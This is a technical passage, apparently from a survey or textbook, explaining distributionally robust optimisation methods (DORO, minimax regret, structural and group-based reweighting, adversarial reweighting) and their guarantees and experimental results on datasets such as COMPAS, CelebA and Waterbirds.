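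The assumption that one model is close to the truth at every input is essential. If we assume only that some model in the class has a small average error over the training distribution, the class might contain only the bad model, and any method that has to choose from the class would have the amplified error.

Amortila and colleagues apply their method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Covariate shift is inherent in this problem because a new way of acting leads to situations that were rare in the data. When the system learns from a fixed data set, using their method instead of least squares removes a factor of $\sqrt C$ from the misspecification term in the guarantee. Here $C$ bounds the ratio of how often any candidate strategy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data.

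The method is so far a theoretical remedy. The condition on $|f-g|$ makes the objective discontinuous and non-convex, and Amortila and colleagues say it does not appear computationally tractable. Their proof covers squared error and finite model classes, not classification. They also leave open how common misspecification amplification is in practice.

Later work studies the same interaction in other settings. The 2025 paper on spectral algorithms proves convergence rates for a family of kernel methods when the true function lies outside the model class and the input distribution shifts. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) studies active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which inputs to have labeled and so creates its own covariate shift. It separates the error due to that shift from the amplification of the model's misfit. Inputs that would be the most informative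 if the model were correct can therefore be a poor choice when it is wrong.

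## When the worst case is mostly noise

When an adversary can reweight individual examples, the weights depend only on the examples' losses. This helps a neglected population if the model's high losses come mainly from that population. But wrong labels, corrupted inputs and unpredictable outcomes also produce high losses.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 1,000 scans. Forty come from an unusual type of scanner, and the model gives their correct diagnosis a probability of only 0.3. Another 20 are ordinary scans with the wrong diagnosis on file, and the model gives the recorded diagnosis a probability of 0.02. On the other 940 scans, it gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.95. With cross-entropy loss and Kullback-Leibler weights at $\gamma=1$, each scan's weight is proportional to one over the probability of its recorded diagnosis. This raises the mislabelled scans' share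 of the total weight from 2 to 47 per cent, but raises the share of scans from the unusual scanner only from 4 to 6 per cent.

Unpredictable cases get extra weight for a different reason. If some patients' outcomes are as random as a coin toss, no model can have an expected cross-entropy below 0.69 on them. The adversary can therefore keep giving these patients extra weight even after the model has learned all there is to learn about them.

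### Removing the hardest examples

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much outliers matter on the COMPAS criminal records. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records in three ways: ordinary training, CVaR, and a Pearson ball. Both robust methods were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and in the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down from one pass over the data to the next.

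They then trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this four more times, using a fresh model each time. On the remaining 4,049 records, robust training was stable and performed well. When they flipped 20 per cent of the labels in this cleaned set, ordinary training performed only slightly worse, but both robust methods performed much worse and became unstable again.

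The flipped labels are better evidence than the deleted records, because we know which labels are wrong. A record can have a high loss without being wrong. Even the best models in the study reach only about 69 per cent accuracy on COMPAS, so the deleted fifth of the data probably includes many people whose records were correct but whose behaviour was hard to predict. The instability may also arise because the model's scores are close to zero, where a small change in the parameters can flip many predictions. The losses in the plots are close to 0.69, which is consistent with such scores.

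The remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), assumes that the training distribution is a mixture

$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon\tilde P,$$

where $P$ is the clean distribution and $\tilde P$ can be anything. The developer doesn't know which examples come from $\tilde P$, so the objective uses the split that is most favourable to the model:

$$R_\epsilon(\theta)=\inf_{P'}\big\{R(\theta;P'):\;P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P'+\epsilon\tilde P'\ \text{for some}\ \tilde P'\big\}.$$

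Here $R(\theta;P')$ is the adversarial risk around $P'$. The most favourable split puts the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest loss into $\tilde P'$. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch by loss, drops the top fraction $\epsilon$, computes the adversarial weights on the rest and takes a gradient step. An example dropped early can return later, because the losses change as the model trains.

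In the hospital example, dropping 2 per cent removes exactly the mislabelled scans and leaves the scans from the unusual scanner as the hardest. Dropping 6 per cent removes the unusual scanner's scans as well.

### What the guarantee covers

Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the DORO objective for CVaR at level $\alpha$, and let $\sigma_{2k}$ be the $2k$-th root of the mean of $\ell^{2k}$ on clean data. Zhai and colleagues prove that the CVaR of $\hat\theta$ on the clean distribution exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

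$$\Big(1+\frac1{2k-1}\Big)\frac{\sigma_{2k}}{\alpha}\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\Big)^{1-\frac1{2k}} .$$

If the loss never exceeds $M$, letting $k$ grow without limit gives a bound of about $0.1M$ for 1 per cent contamination and $\alpha=0.1$. If only the mean square of the loss is bounded ($k=1$), the same contamination allows an excess of twice the root mean square loss, which is a weak guarantee. For the Pearson ball the excess grows like $\epsilon^{1/2-1/(2k)}$, so a little contamination raises it more. The theorem also applies only to the true minimiser, which is hard to find for a neural network.

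Another theorem concerns the groups themselves. If every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the clean data, the expected loss of the worst group is at most the larger of three times the DORO risk and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

where $\sigma$ bounds the root mean square loss. This should be compared with what holds for any model without special training. A group with share $\alpha$ can't have an expected loss above $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, since otherwise its losses alone would push the root mean square above $\sigma$. The expression in the theorem is lower than this only when $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ is below $\alpha/9$, so the outliers have to be about nine times rarer than the smallest group.

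### The same data, read in two ways

The guarantee is weak for small groups because a learner can't tell a small group from a small amount of contamination by their losses. Zhai and colleagues use this to prove that no learner can improve the order of the CVaR and Pearson bounds. Their construction uses two models, one with no loss on most of the data and a very high loss on the rest, and another with the same moderate loss everywhere.

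Suppose model A has a loss of 0 on 99 per cent of the examples and 10 on the other 1 per cent, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on all of them. Model B's CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.5 with or without that 1 per cent. Model A's is 1 if the 1 per cent are real people, but if they are recording errors, its CVaR on the clean data is 0.

| | The 1 per cent are a real group | The 1 per cent are errors |
|---|---|---|
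| Model A | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The training data are identical in both columns. Whichever model the developer chooses, its CVaR is 0.5 above the best available in one of the two cases. A developer who uses DORO with $\epsilon=0.01$ gets model A and in effect assumes that the hardest 1 per cent are errors, while one who uses CVaR without discarding gets model B and in effect assumes that they are not.

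Real data can present the same ambiguity. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a deep-learning outlier detector applied to face photographs. Many of the images it flagged showed African Americans, who made up less than 15 per cent of the data set. Others were flagged because of a wrong label, such as an incorrect "male" tag. A developer who discarded all the flagged images would remove part of an under-represented group along with the errors.

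Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) object to DORO on these grounds in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*. DORO works as intended only if outliers have higher losses than the minority, and they point out that this assumption can easily fail. In the hospital example, it would fail if the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.01 on scans from the unusual scanner. Dropping 2 per cent of the data would then delete half of those scans and keep every wrong label.

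Their alternative uses the direction of each example's loss gradient as well as the size of its loss. In logistic regression, this gradient is the input multiplied by the prediction error, and it shows which way the example would move the model. Gradients from a neglected group tend to point in similar directions, whereas those from stray errors are scattered. The method clusters the gradients, discards isolated points, and then minimises the loss of the worst cluster. This helps with scattered errors, but a systematic error, such as one annotator's misunderstanding of the instructions, could form its own cluster and be mistaken for a group.

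### DORO's results depend on group labels

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA (162,770 celebrity photographs, in which the task is to recognise blond hair) and CivilComments (269,038 online comments, of which the classifier must recognise the toxic ones). They defined 4 overlapping groups on COMPAS and 16 on each of the other two datasets, but did not use the groups in training. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, in per cent.

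| Data set | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Pearson | Pearson with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Discarding examples improved both robust methods on every data set, though often by less than the measurement uncertainty. On CelebA, discarding 0.5 per cent of each batch worked best, and discarding too much lowered accuracy. Blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, make up 0.85 per cent of the training photographs. By the calculation above, the group guarantee is useful for them only if contamination is below about 0.1 per cent.

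The larger problem is how the researchers chose the models. They saved a model after every pass over the data and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. When they instead kept the CelebA model with the best average accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of CVaR with DORO fell from 72.2 to 45.4 per cent. A model trained in the ordinary way and selected by the same rule reached 45.8 per cent. Selecting by the lowest CVaR or DORO risk did not solve this problem either.

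So most of the gain on CelebA depended on the group labels in the validation set. Part of it may come from having more varied models to choose from. The worst-group accuracy of CVaR with DORO varied from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for ordinary training, and a developer who can see the groups can choose the model from a pass where that accuracy was high.

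Zeng and colleagues ran DORO without any group labels and found much the same. On COMPAS, DORO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 47 per cent. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, DORO reached 59 per cent and ordinary training 61 per cent. When they corrupted about 5 per cent of the Waterbirds images or labels, DORO did better, with 66 per cent against 52 per cent for ordinary training. Their own clustering method reached 69 per cent on the uncorrupted images, well below the 87 per cent of a method given the true groups.

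### Clean examples from outside

Recent methods avoid the ambiguity by adding information that the training losses lack. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. It compares each training example with validation examples of the same label from under-represented groups, and gives it more weight the closer its features match. A photograph of a landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the validation photographs of waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight even though its loss is high.

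Their tests also show that knowing the groups is not enough. On Waterbirds, group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst named group, had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6 per cent with the original labels. This fell to 52.2 per cent when 30 per cent of the training labels were wrong, while the new method's accuracy fell from 90.9 to 85.3 per cent. When only the minority groups had wrong labels, at a rate of 60 per cent, the new method's accuracy was still 78.3 per cent. With most of the minority's labels wrong, no method could learn the right answer from the training labels alone.

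*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a trusted, group-labelled set. It estimates how giving more weight to each remaining training example would affect performance on that set. When up to 40 per cent of the labels outside the trusted set were wrong, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all mislabelled minority examples had weights near zero.

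Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that a method should treat errors in the training data and changes in the test distribution as separate problems. They propose checking that the method reduces to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to standard robust training when there are no outliers. DORO passes both checks, but Li and colleagues advise against f-divergence balls for contaminated data because these tend to amplify extreme examples. They prove their own guarantee for Wasserstein balls.

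### Comparing each distribution with its own best

Correct data can mislead the adversary too, if some distributions are noisier than others. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to replace risk by regret. A model's regret on a distribution is its risk there minus the lowest risk that any model in the class reaches on it:

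$$\text{Regret}_q(f)=R_q(f)-\inf_{f'\in\mathcal F}R_q(f').$$

Minimax regret training picks the model whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest, where regret is a model's loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss any model in the class can achieve on it. In ordinary training on a single distribution, subtracting that lowest loss doesn't change which model is picked, because it is the same for every model. The subtraction matters when the adversary compares distributions, because the lowest achievable loss can differ between them.

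Their example has two possible test distributions, one where the outcome is always 0.1 and one where it is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. The only allowed predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, and they are scored by squared error. The coin toss has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so predicting 0.3 has a risk of $0.2^2+0.25=0.29$ under that distribution, and predicting 0.6 has a risk of $0.1^2+0.25=0.26$.

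| Prediction | Risk, constant | Risk, coin | Worst risk | Regret, constant | Regret, coin | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimizing worst-case risk selects 0.6, which is far from the constant 0.1, because it lowers the risk on the coin by 0.03. Nearly all of the coin's risk is noise that no prediction can remove. Minimax regret selects 0.3, which is within 0.2 of both means.

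The problem remains when any number is allowed, not just the short list of candidates. Worst-case risk then selects 0.5, the mean of the coin, which it would also select if the coin were the only distribution. Minimax regret still selects 0.3.

The same can happen with error rates. Suppose one classifier misclassifies 12 per cent of patients at hospital A and 30 per cent at hospital B, where diagnoses are much less reliable. Another misclassifies 2 per cent at A and 31 per cent at B. If these are the only candidates, minimising worst-case risk means choosing the first, because its highest error rate is 30 per cent rather than 31. But its largest regret is 10 percentage points, compared with 1 for the second.

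### A case where regret chooses badly

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimizing worst-case risk leads to the more sensible choice. It has three models and two distributions, with the following risks and regrets.

| Model | Risk on 1 | Risk on 2 | Worst risk | Regret on 1 | Regret on 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
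| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model B. Most people would prefer model C, because it is only 0.01 worse on distribution 1 and 0.5 better on distribution 2. Worst-case risk selects model C.

Model A is perfect on distribution 1 and useless on distribution 2, so neither criterion would select it, but regret on distribution 1 is measured against it. Models B and C therefore both have large regret there, and the tiny difference between them determines which one minimax regret selects. If the developer removes model A from the class, model B's largest regret is still 0.5, but model C's falls to 0.01, so minimax regret selects model C. The choice between two models can thus depend on a third that nobody would use. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this could happen in practice when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

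### What regret training guarantees

For a bounded loss that changes smoothly with the prediction, and a finite list of allowed reweightings, Agarwal and Zhang prove that with high probability the trained model $\hat f$ satisfies

$$\sup_q\text{Regret}_q(\hat f)\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sup_q\text{Regret}_q(f)+O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $B$ is the largest density ratio the adversary may use. The constant depends on the complexity of the model class and, logarithmically, on the number of reweightings. A sharper version replaces $B$ in the main term by the root mean square of the weights. For a reweighting at Pearson divergence $\delta$ this is $\sqrt{1+\delta}$, so a few very large weights do less damage than the short formula suggests.

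With squared error and a convex model class, meaning one that contains all averages of its models, the error term improves to the order of $B/n$. The error for worst-case risk does not improve in this way. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with two distributions where it shrinks no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$, because raw losses fluctuate more than differences between losses.

More data reduces only the error term. The minimum on the right of the bound measures the harm from misspecification, since it is positive when no single model is best under every allowed distribution. It is 0.03 in the coin example. If the class has a dominant strategy, the minimum is zero, and the trained model approaches the best achievable risk under each of these distributions. The ordinary model does too under the conditions that Wen and colleagues identified, so regret is no reason to abandon it in a well-specified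 covariate shift.

Minimising worst-case risk can do harm even when the input reveals whether the outcome comes from the constant or the coin, so that a model can make a separate prediction for each. If the model predicts 0.5 for the coin, its worst-case risk is 0.25 for any prediction between −0.4 and 0.6 for the constant. Minimising worst-case risk therefore allows any prediction in that range for the constant, while minimax regret and ordinary training both give 0.1.

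Regret doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels, though, because it removes only the noise that also affects the best rival model. If the adversary can put all its weight on mislabelled examples, a flexible rival can fit those labels with no loss, so a model that predicts the true labels has a large regret.

### Estimating the best achievable loss

A developer has to estimate the lowest achievable risk on each distribution before subtracting it. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) makes this estimate during training and shows that, for convex problems, the resulting bias stays under control. The estimate can still be unreliable for groups with few examples.

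Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, apply regret to groups of patients who have had different medical tests. Patients with few informative tests have a high loss under any model, so minimizing worst-case risk can focus training on them without benefit. The researchers estimate each group's lowest achievable loss by cross-validation, then subtract a margin for uncertainty from the estimate to avoid overlooking a group that could still improve.

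Regret training clearly helped on artificial data, where the lowest possible losses could be calculated. With a rare group of 100 examples and no tests shared between groups, minimising the worst group's loss gave a largest regret of 0.27, while minimising the largest regret reduced it to 0.12. On a national health survey, where the groups' lowest possible losses were similar, the two objectives gave similar results, at 0.28 and 0.26.

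On heart disease data from four hospitals, regret training did worse, at 0.28 against 0.20. The Swiss hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin lowered the estimate of that hospital's best achievable loss from 0.24 to 0.08. This made the hospital look much further from its optimum than it probably was.

Regret can be useful even to someone who cares only about risk. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) uses a few underlying dimensions to summarise data from several domains. When the noise in the training data differed between domains, minimising the largest regret approximately recovered the solution for noise-free data. It also gave a lower worst-case reconstruction error than minimising that error directly.

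### Choosing between risk and regret

If the lowest achievable risk is the same on every allowed distribution, the two criteria always select the same model, and risk is simpler to use because it doesn't require estimating that minimum. When noise levels differ, the choice depends on how the result will be used. An insurer that must be able to pay its claims whatever mix of customers it attracts should use risk, because a large loss costs it just as much even if no model could have avoided it.

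Regret is the better target for a developer who wants to know where training can still improve the model. Measuring it requires enough data from each distribution to estimate the lowest achievable risk, and that estimate should not come from a specialised model that would be useless on the other distributions. If some labels are likely to be wrong, a small set of checked examples is more useful than either regret or worst-case risk.

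Reporting both risk and regret for each group is also useful. If both are high, the class contains a better model for the group, and giving the group more weight may help to find it. If the risk is high but the regret is low, reweighting can do little more to reduce the risk, and the hospital should consider collecting better information for that group. Konti and colleagues prove that recording additional tests for the same patients never raises the lowest achievable loss, provided that the model can ignore the tests.

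## Limiting the adversary to groups

The theorems of Hu and colleagues depend on an adversary that can set the weight of every example separately. Their remedy is to have the developer sort the training data into groups and let the adversary change only the groups' proportions, so all members of a group get the same weight.

Suppose group $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of the training distribution, and the model's expected loss on it is $R_s(\theta)$. The developer solves

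$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_s p_s w_s R_s(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_s\ge 0,\quad \sum_s p_s w_s=1,\quad \sum_s p_s f(w_s)\le\delta .$$

The inner maximum is the structural adversarial risk. It never exceeds the adversarial risk for the same divergence and radius, because every change in the group proportions is also a reweighting of examples.

The adversary's weights have the same form as before, with group losses in place of individual ones. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence they are

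$$w_s=\frac{\exp(R_s/\gamma)}{\sum_t p_t\exp(R_t/\gamma)},$$

and for the Pearson divergence they are

$$w_s=1+\sqrt\delta\,\frac{R_s-R}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\sum_s p_s(R_s-R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary risk. Putting the Pearson weights into the objective gives

$$\text{structural adversarial risk}=R+\sqrt\delta\,\sigma .$$

The second term measures how unevenly the model performs across the groups. As before, the formula holds only if no weight is negative. With two groups and $\delta=0.5$, this means the group with the higher loss can make up at most two thirds of the data.

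### Two classifiers with the same error rate

Two classifiers can each be wrong on 10 per cent of the data but distribute their mistakes differently. One might spread them evenly, while the other misclassifies every member of a group that makes up 10 per cent of the data and no one else. By Theorem 1, both have the same worst-case error over the joint ball, which is about 31 per cent when the Pearson radius is 0.5.

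The structural measure does separate them. The table adds a third classifier, which is wrong about half of the small group.

| Error in the small group | Error elsewhere | Ordinary error | Joint ball | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 10% | 31% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 31% | 31% |

The adversary gives the small group a weight of 3.12 against the classifier in the last row, so the group grows from 10 to 31 per cent of the data. Changing the proportions does not help the adversary against the classifier in the first row.

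The difference comes from the variance of the losses, which is 0.09 for all three classifiers and can be divided into a part between groups and a part within them. The joint adversary can exploit both parts, but the structural adversary can exploit only the part between groups, which is zero in the first row and the full 0.09 in the last.

### Choosing the groups

Structural risk depends on how the data are grouped. If the developer had grouped the data by month, and the small group made up a tenth of every month, all three classifiers would have a structural risk of 10 per cent. Structural risk equals the ordinary risk when all the examples are in a single group. When each example is its own group, it equals the adversarial risk on the sample, and the theorems apply again.

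Hu and colleagues let the developer choose the groups, based on knowledge of what might change. The simplest option is to group data by class label, or by subcategories of a class, such as types of flu. The developer can also group data by the time or place of collection, since data from the same situation are likely to become more or less common together.

Very small groups tend to make the estimated structural risk too high. Suppose a classifier has a true error of 10 per cent in each of ten equal groups, and the test set has 20 examples per group. The measured error rates will differ by chance, and with $\delta=0.5$ the estimated structural risk will typically be around 14 per cent instead of 10. In training, the adversary gives extra weight to whichever group has a high error by chance. For linear models, Hu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating the best parameters shrinks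 at least as fast as $N^{-1/4}$. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate, though they expect that a proof for a specific divergence might recover the usual rate.

The choice of divergence also matters, since a Kullback-Leibler adversary with the same radius could raise the small group's share in the example to about half of the data. To choose the radius $\delta$, Hu and colleagues suggest estimating both terms of the Pearson formula by cross-validation and increasing $\delta$ until the balance between average error and evenness is acceptable.

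### Tests against the specified shift

Hu and colleagues compared ordinary, joint-ball and structural training on eight data sets, ranging from 748 examples (*blood*) to 70,000 (MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits). They used linear models trained with cross-entropy, set the radius to 0.5, and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data.

In one set of experiments the groups were the class labels. In another the researchers merged classes into broader ones and used the original classes as the groups. For MNIST, for example, the task became telling odd from even digits, and the ten digits were the groups. The table gives some of the error rates, in per cent, for the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

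| Data set and groups | Ordinary error: ordinary / joint / structural training | Structural error: ordinary / joint / structural training |
|---|---|---|
| *blood*, labels | 22.4 / 26.7 / 33.4 | 62.3 / 53.5 / 36.7 |
| *adult*, labels | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7 | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1 |
| *satimage*, labels | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2 | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6 |
| *satimage*, subcategories | 36.4 / 44.2 / 40.7 | 62.1 / 66.2 / 50.5 |
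| MNIST, subcategories | 13.3 / 13.7 / 17.3 | 22.6 / 23.2 / 19.9 |

Structural training had the lowest structural error in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but it usually raised the ordinary error, and on *blood* it did so by 11 percentage points. The Pearson results for *blood* are similar. The standard deviation of the error rates across the two labels, which the formula gives directly in the Pearson case, fell from about 36 to 5 percentage points.

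Joint-ball training did worse than ordinary training on the structural measure in nine of the 12 comparisons. Its apparent gain on *blood* is not reliable, because the result had a standard deviation of 10.6 points across splits and joint-ball training did slightly worse than ordinary training with the Pearson divergence. The joint-ball model's logistic loss on *blood* was also 0.69 by all three measures, so its scores were close to zero.

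The exception among the 12 is *satimage* with labels as groups. Structural training raised the ordinary error on this task by 7 points and left the structural error unchanged, but it lowered the structural cross-entropy slightly, from 1.41 to 1.38. So the gap between surrogate loss and error rate that undermines joint-ball training can also affect structural training. Using the Pearson divergence gave a small gain on this task, but none on the subcategories of *letter*, a set of images of letters.

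These experiments evaluated classifiers on the training objective, with the same groups, divergence and radius, but with the 0-1 loss in place of cross-entropy. The results therefore show that structural training protects against the shift that the developer specified, but they are not evidence about shifts that cut across the groups or change the data within them. The experiments also left out a simple alternative for label shifts, which is to give every label equal total weight. Słowik and Bottou showed that structural training is equivalent to ordinary training on some mixture of the groups. With two labels, a single number determines the mixture, and a developer could find it by trying a few values.

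### When nobody knows the groups

Developers often have no group labels, perhaps because the law forbids collecting them or because nobody knows which groups matter. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the joint ball when labels are missing. They assume that the data are a mixture of unknown groups, each making up at least a share $\alpha$ of the total.

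They argue that if a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, no example can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in the group as in the whole. This bound on the density ratio limits the Pearson divergence to $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. The group's distribution therefore lies inside the joint ball of that radius, so its expected loss is at most the adversarial risk. This holds for every group of that size.

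For a group that makes up a tenth of the data, the radius is 81, but a much smaller one is enough. The ratio averages one and never exceeds $1/\alpha$, so its mean square is at most $1/\alpha$ and the divergence is at most $1/\alpha-1$, which is 9 for this group. By the same formula, the radius of 0.5 in the experiments above is guaranteed to cover a group only if it makes up at least two thirds of the data.

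Hashimoto and colleagues were especially interested in systems that developers retrain on data from the systems' own users. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it, so the next version has less data from them and works even worse for them. For example, a system might have to give the same number to two groups of users, one that wants −1 and one that wants 1, where the loss is the distance from what the user wants. Ordinary training gives the median, which is the number the larger group wants, however small its majority. With a minority of 10 per cent, robust training gives a number close to 0.

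They simulated this process for a linear classifier and two groups. One boundary was accurate for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone was only 50 per cent accurate on the other. In every round, 1,000 new users joined each group, and existing users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate. With ordinary training, the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With robust training, it stayed at about 80 per cent. Even when the minority made up 1 per cent of the data, the robust classifier was about 75 per cent accurate on that group.

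Although this result concerns error rates, it is consistent with Hu and colleagues, because the set-up does not meet the conditions of their lemma on calibration. The robust objective gave no weight to examples with a logistic loss below 0.95, which corresponds to a margin above about −0.46. Examples near the boundary therefore had no influence, so the steeper loss was not calibrated. A linear model also could not fit both groups perfectly, and the data contained no wrong labels for the adversary to put weight on. The simulation shows that joint-ball training can protect a minority when high losses identify it.

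The second experiment tested an autocomplete system for tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten simple language models, half of them robustly, on different mixtures of the dialects. They then had crowdworkers retype tweets using one of the systems, and used the 1,000 responses they collected to simulate how user numbers would change. Robust training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority group.

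The researchers had assigned each worker to a dialect, so the workers did not necessarily speak it. The minority group was also more satisfied than the majority, apparently because people especially valued having slang completed. Still, robust training achieved its goal here as measured by the workers' satisfaction, which was not defined by any training loss.

### Does the bound answer the theorem?

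For error rates, a guarantee for every sufficiently large group adds nothing to what a developer can work out from the ordinary error rate. It therefore does not conflict with Theorem 1, although it may seem to.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5 per cent of the data, and a group makes up a tenth of the data. The group's error rate is at most 50 per cent, which it reaches if all the mistakes fall in that group. This bound is $e/\alpha$, where $e$ is the overall error rate and $\alpha$ is the group's share of the data. According to the formula of Zhai and colleagues, it is also the CVaR of the 0-1 loss. The joint ball gives a weaker bound of 70 per cent at radius 9. At radius 81, its bound is 100 per cent for any classifier with an overall error rate above 1.2 per cent.

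The surrogate loss used in training cannot give a tighter bound on a group's error rate than counting mistakes does. With two labels, every mistake has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so a group's error rate is at most its expected logistic loss divided by 0.69. The adversarial risk limits that loss. But the adversary can put weights of $1/\alpha$ on mistakes until they fill a share $\alpha$ of the data or run out. The reweighted loss is then at least 0.69 times $e/\alpha$, or 0.69 if $e$ exceeds $\alpha$. Dividing by 0.69 gives a bound of at least $e/\alpha$, or 1 if $e$ exceeds $\alpha$, which counting mistakes already gives.

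In practice, the surrogate loss can give a far higher bound on a group's error rate than counting mistakes does. On *phishing*, one of Hu and colleagues' data sets, joint-ball training with the Pearson divergence gave a worst-case logistic loss of 0.40 and an ordinary error of 6.1 per cent. For a group that makes up two thirds of the data, that loss implies an error rate of at most 58 per cent, but the rate would be only 9 per cent even if every mistake fell in the group.

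The bound is more useful when the loss itself matters, as in regression or predicting the next word. It is then tight if losses vary much more between groups than within them. It is loose if a group that does well on average contains a few people with very high losses, because the adversary concentrates on those people instead of on the group that does worst.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing Hu and colleagues on how loose the bound can be for the 0-1 loss. They call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the implied minority may not be the group that has suffered discrimination. Joint-ball training may still lower a group's error rate, as it did in their simulation, but the bound does not show that it will.

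### Adversaries that can only find simple patterns

The developer can limit the adversary to groups that a simple rule can describe, which is a compromise between naming the groups and letting the adversary choose weights freely. Zhai and colleagues class such methods with structural training, because both avoid the negative result by assuming that a parametric model can represent the test population.

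Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, make the adversary a second model. It sees an example's features and label and returns a score $a(x,y)$ between 0 and 1. The weight of example $i$ is

$$1+\frac{a(x_i,y_i)}{\frac1N\sum_j a(x_j,y_j)} .$$

The weights average two, so half of the total weight is spread evenly, as in ordinary training, and the adversary controls only the other half. In the experiments, the score was the output of a linear model passed through a sigmoid. Such a model can raise the weight of, say, people with a low income and a positive label, but it can't pick out scattered individuals with wrong labels.

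They tested the method on *adult*, where the task is to predict income, on law school admissions (LSAC) and on the COMPAS criminal records. They removed race and sex from the data and used them only for evaluation. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table gives the AUC in the worst group. The second column shows results for the method of Hashimoto and colleagues, with its threshold tuned for the best overall AUC.

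| Data set | Ordinary | Joint ball | Linear adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The linear adversary avoided the large losses of the joint ball on LSAC and COMPAS, but its gains over ordinary training were small, and on COMPAS the worst group did slightly worse. Lahoti and colleagues suggest two reasons for that. A linear model could predict race from the other features and the label with only 61 per cent accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90 per cent on *adult*, and the COMPAS labels are known to be noisy. The two accuracies are hard to compare without knowing the largest group's share of each dataset, because always predicting that group would give an accuracy equal to its share.

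The gain was larger for the smallest group in *adult*, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. Much of this gain may come from balancing the labels. Positive examples make up 23 per cent of the data, and the adversary gave high weights to all of them, including those the model already got right. Weighting people by the rarity of their group alone gave an AUC of 0.883, while weighting by the rarity of group and label together gave 0.932. The linear adversary did slightly better than the combined weighting without being given the groups.

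Wrong labels still harm both robust methods, which got worse when Lahoti and colleagues flipped random labels in *adult*. The two methods performed about equally with up to 20 per cent of labels wrong. Beyond that, the joint ball, which the researchers had set to protect groups making up at least 20 per cent of the data, deteriorated much faster.

### A language model as the adversary

A linear adversary is of little use for raw text. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) instead uses a language model, which can assign a probability to any pair of text and label. The classifier still learns only from real examples, each weighted by its probability under the adversary divided by its probability under the same kind of model fitted to the unchanged training data.

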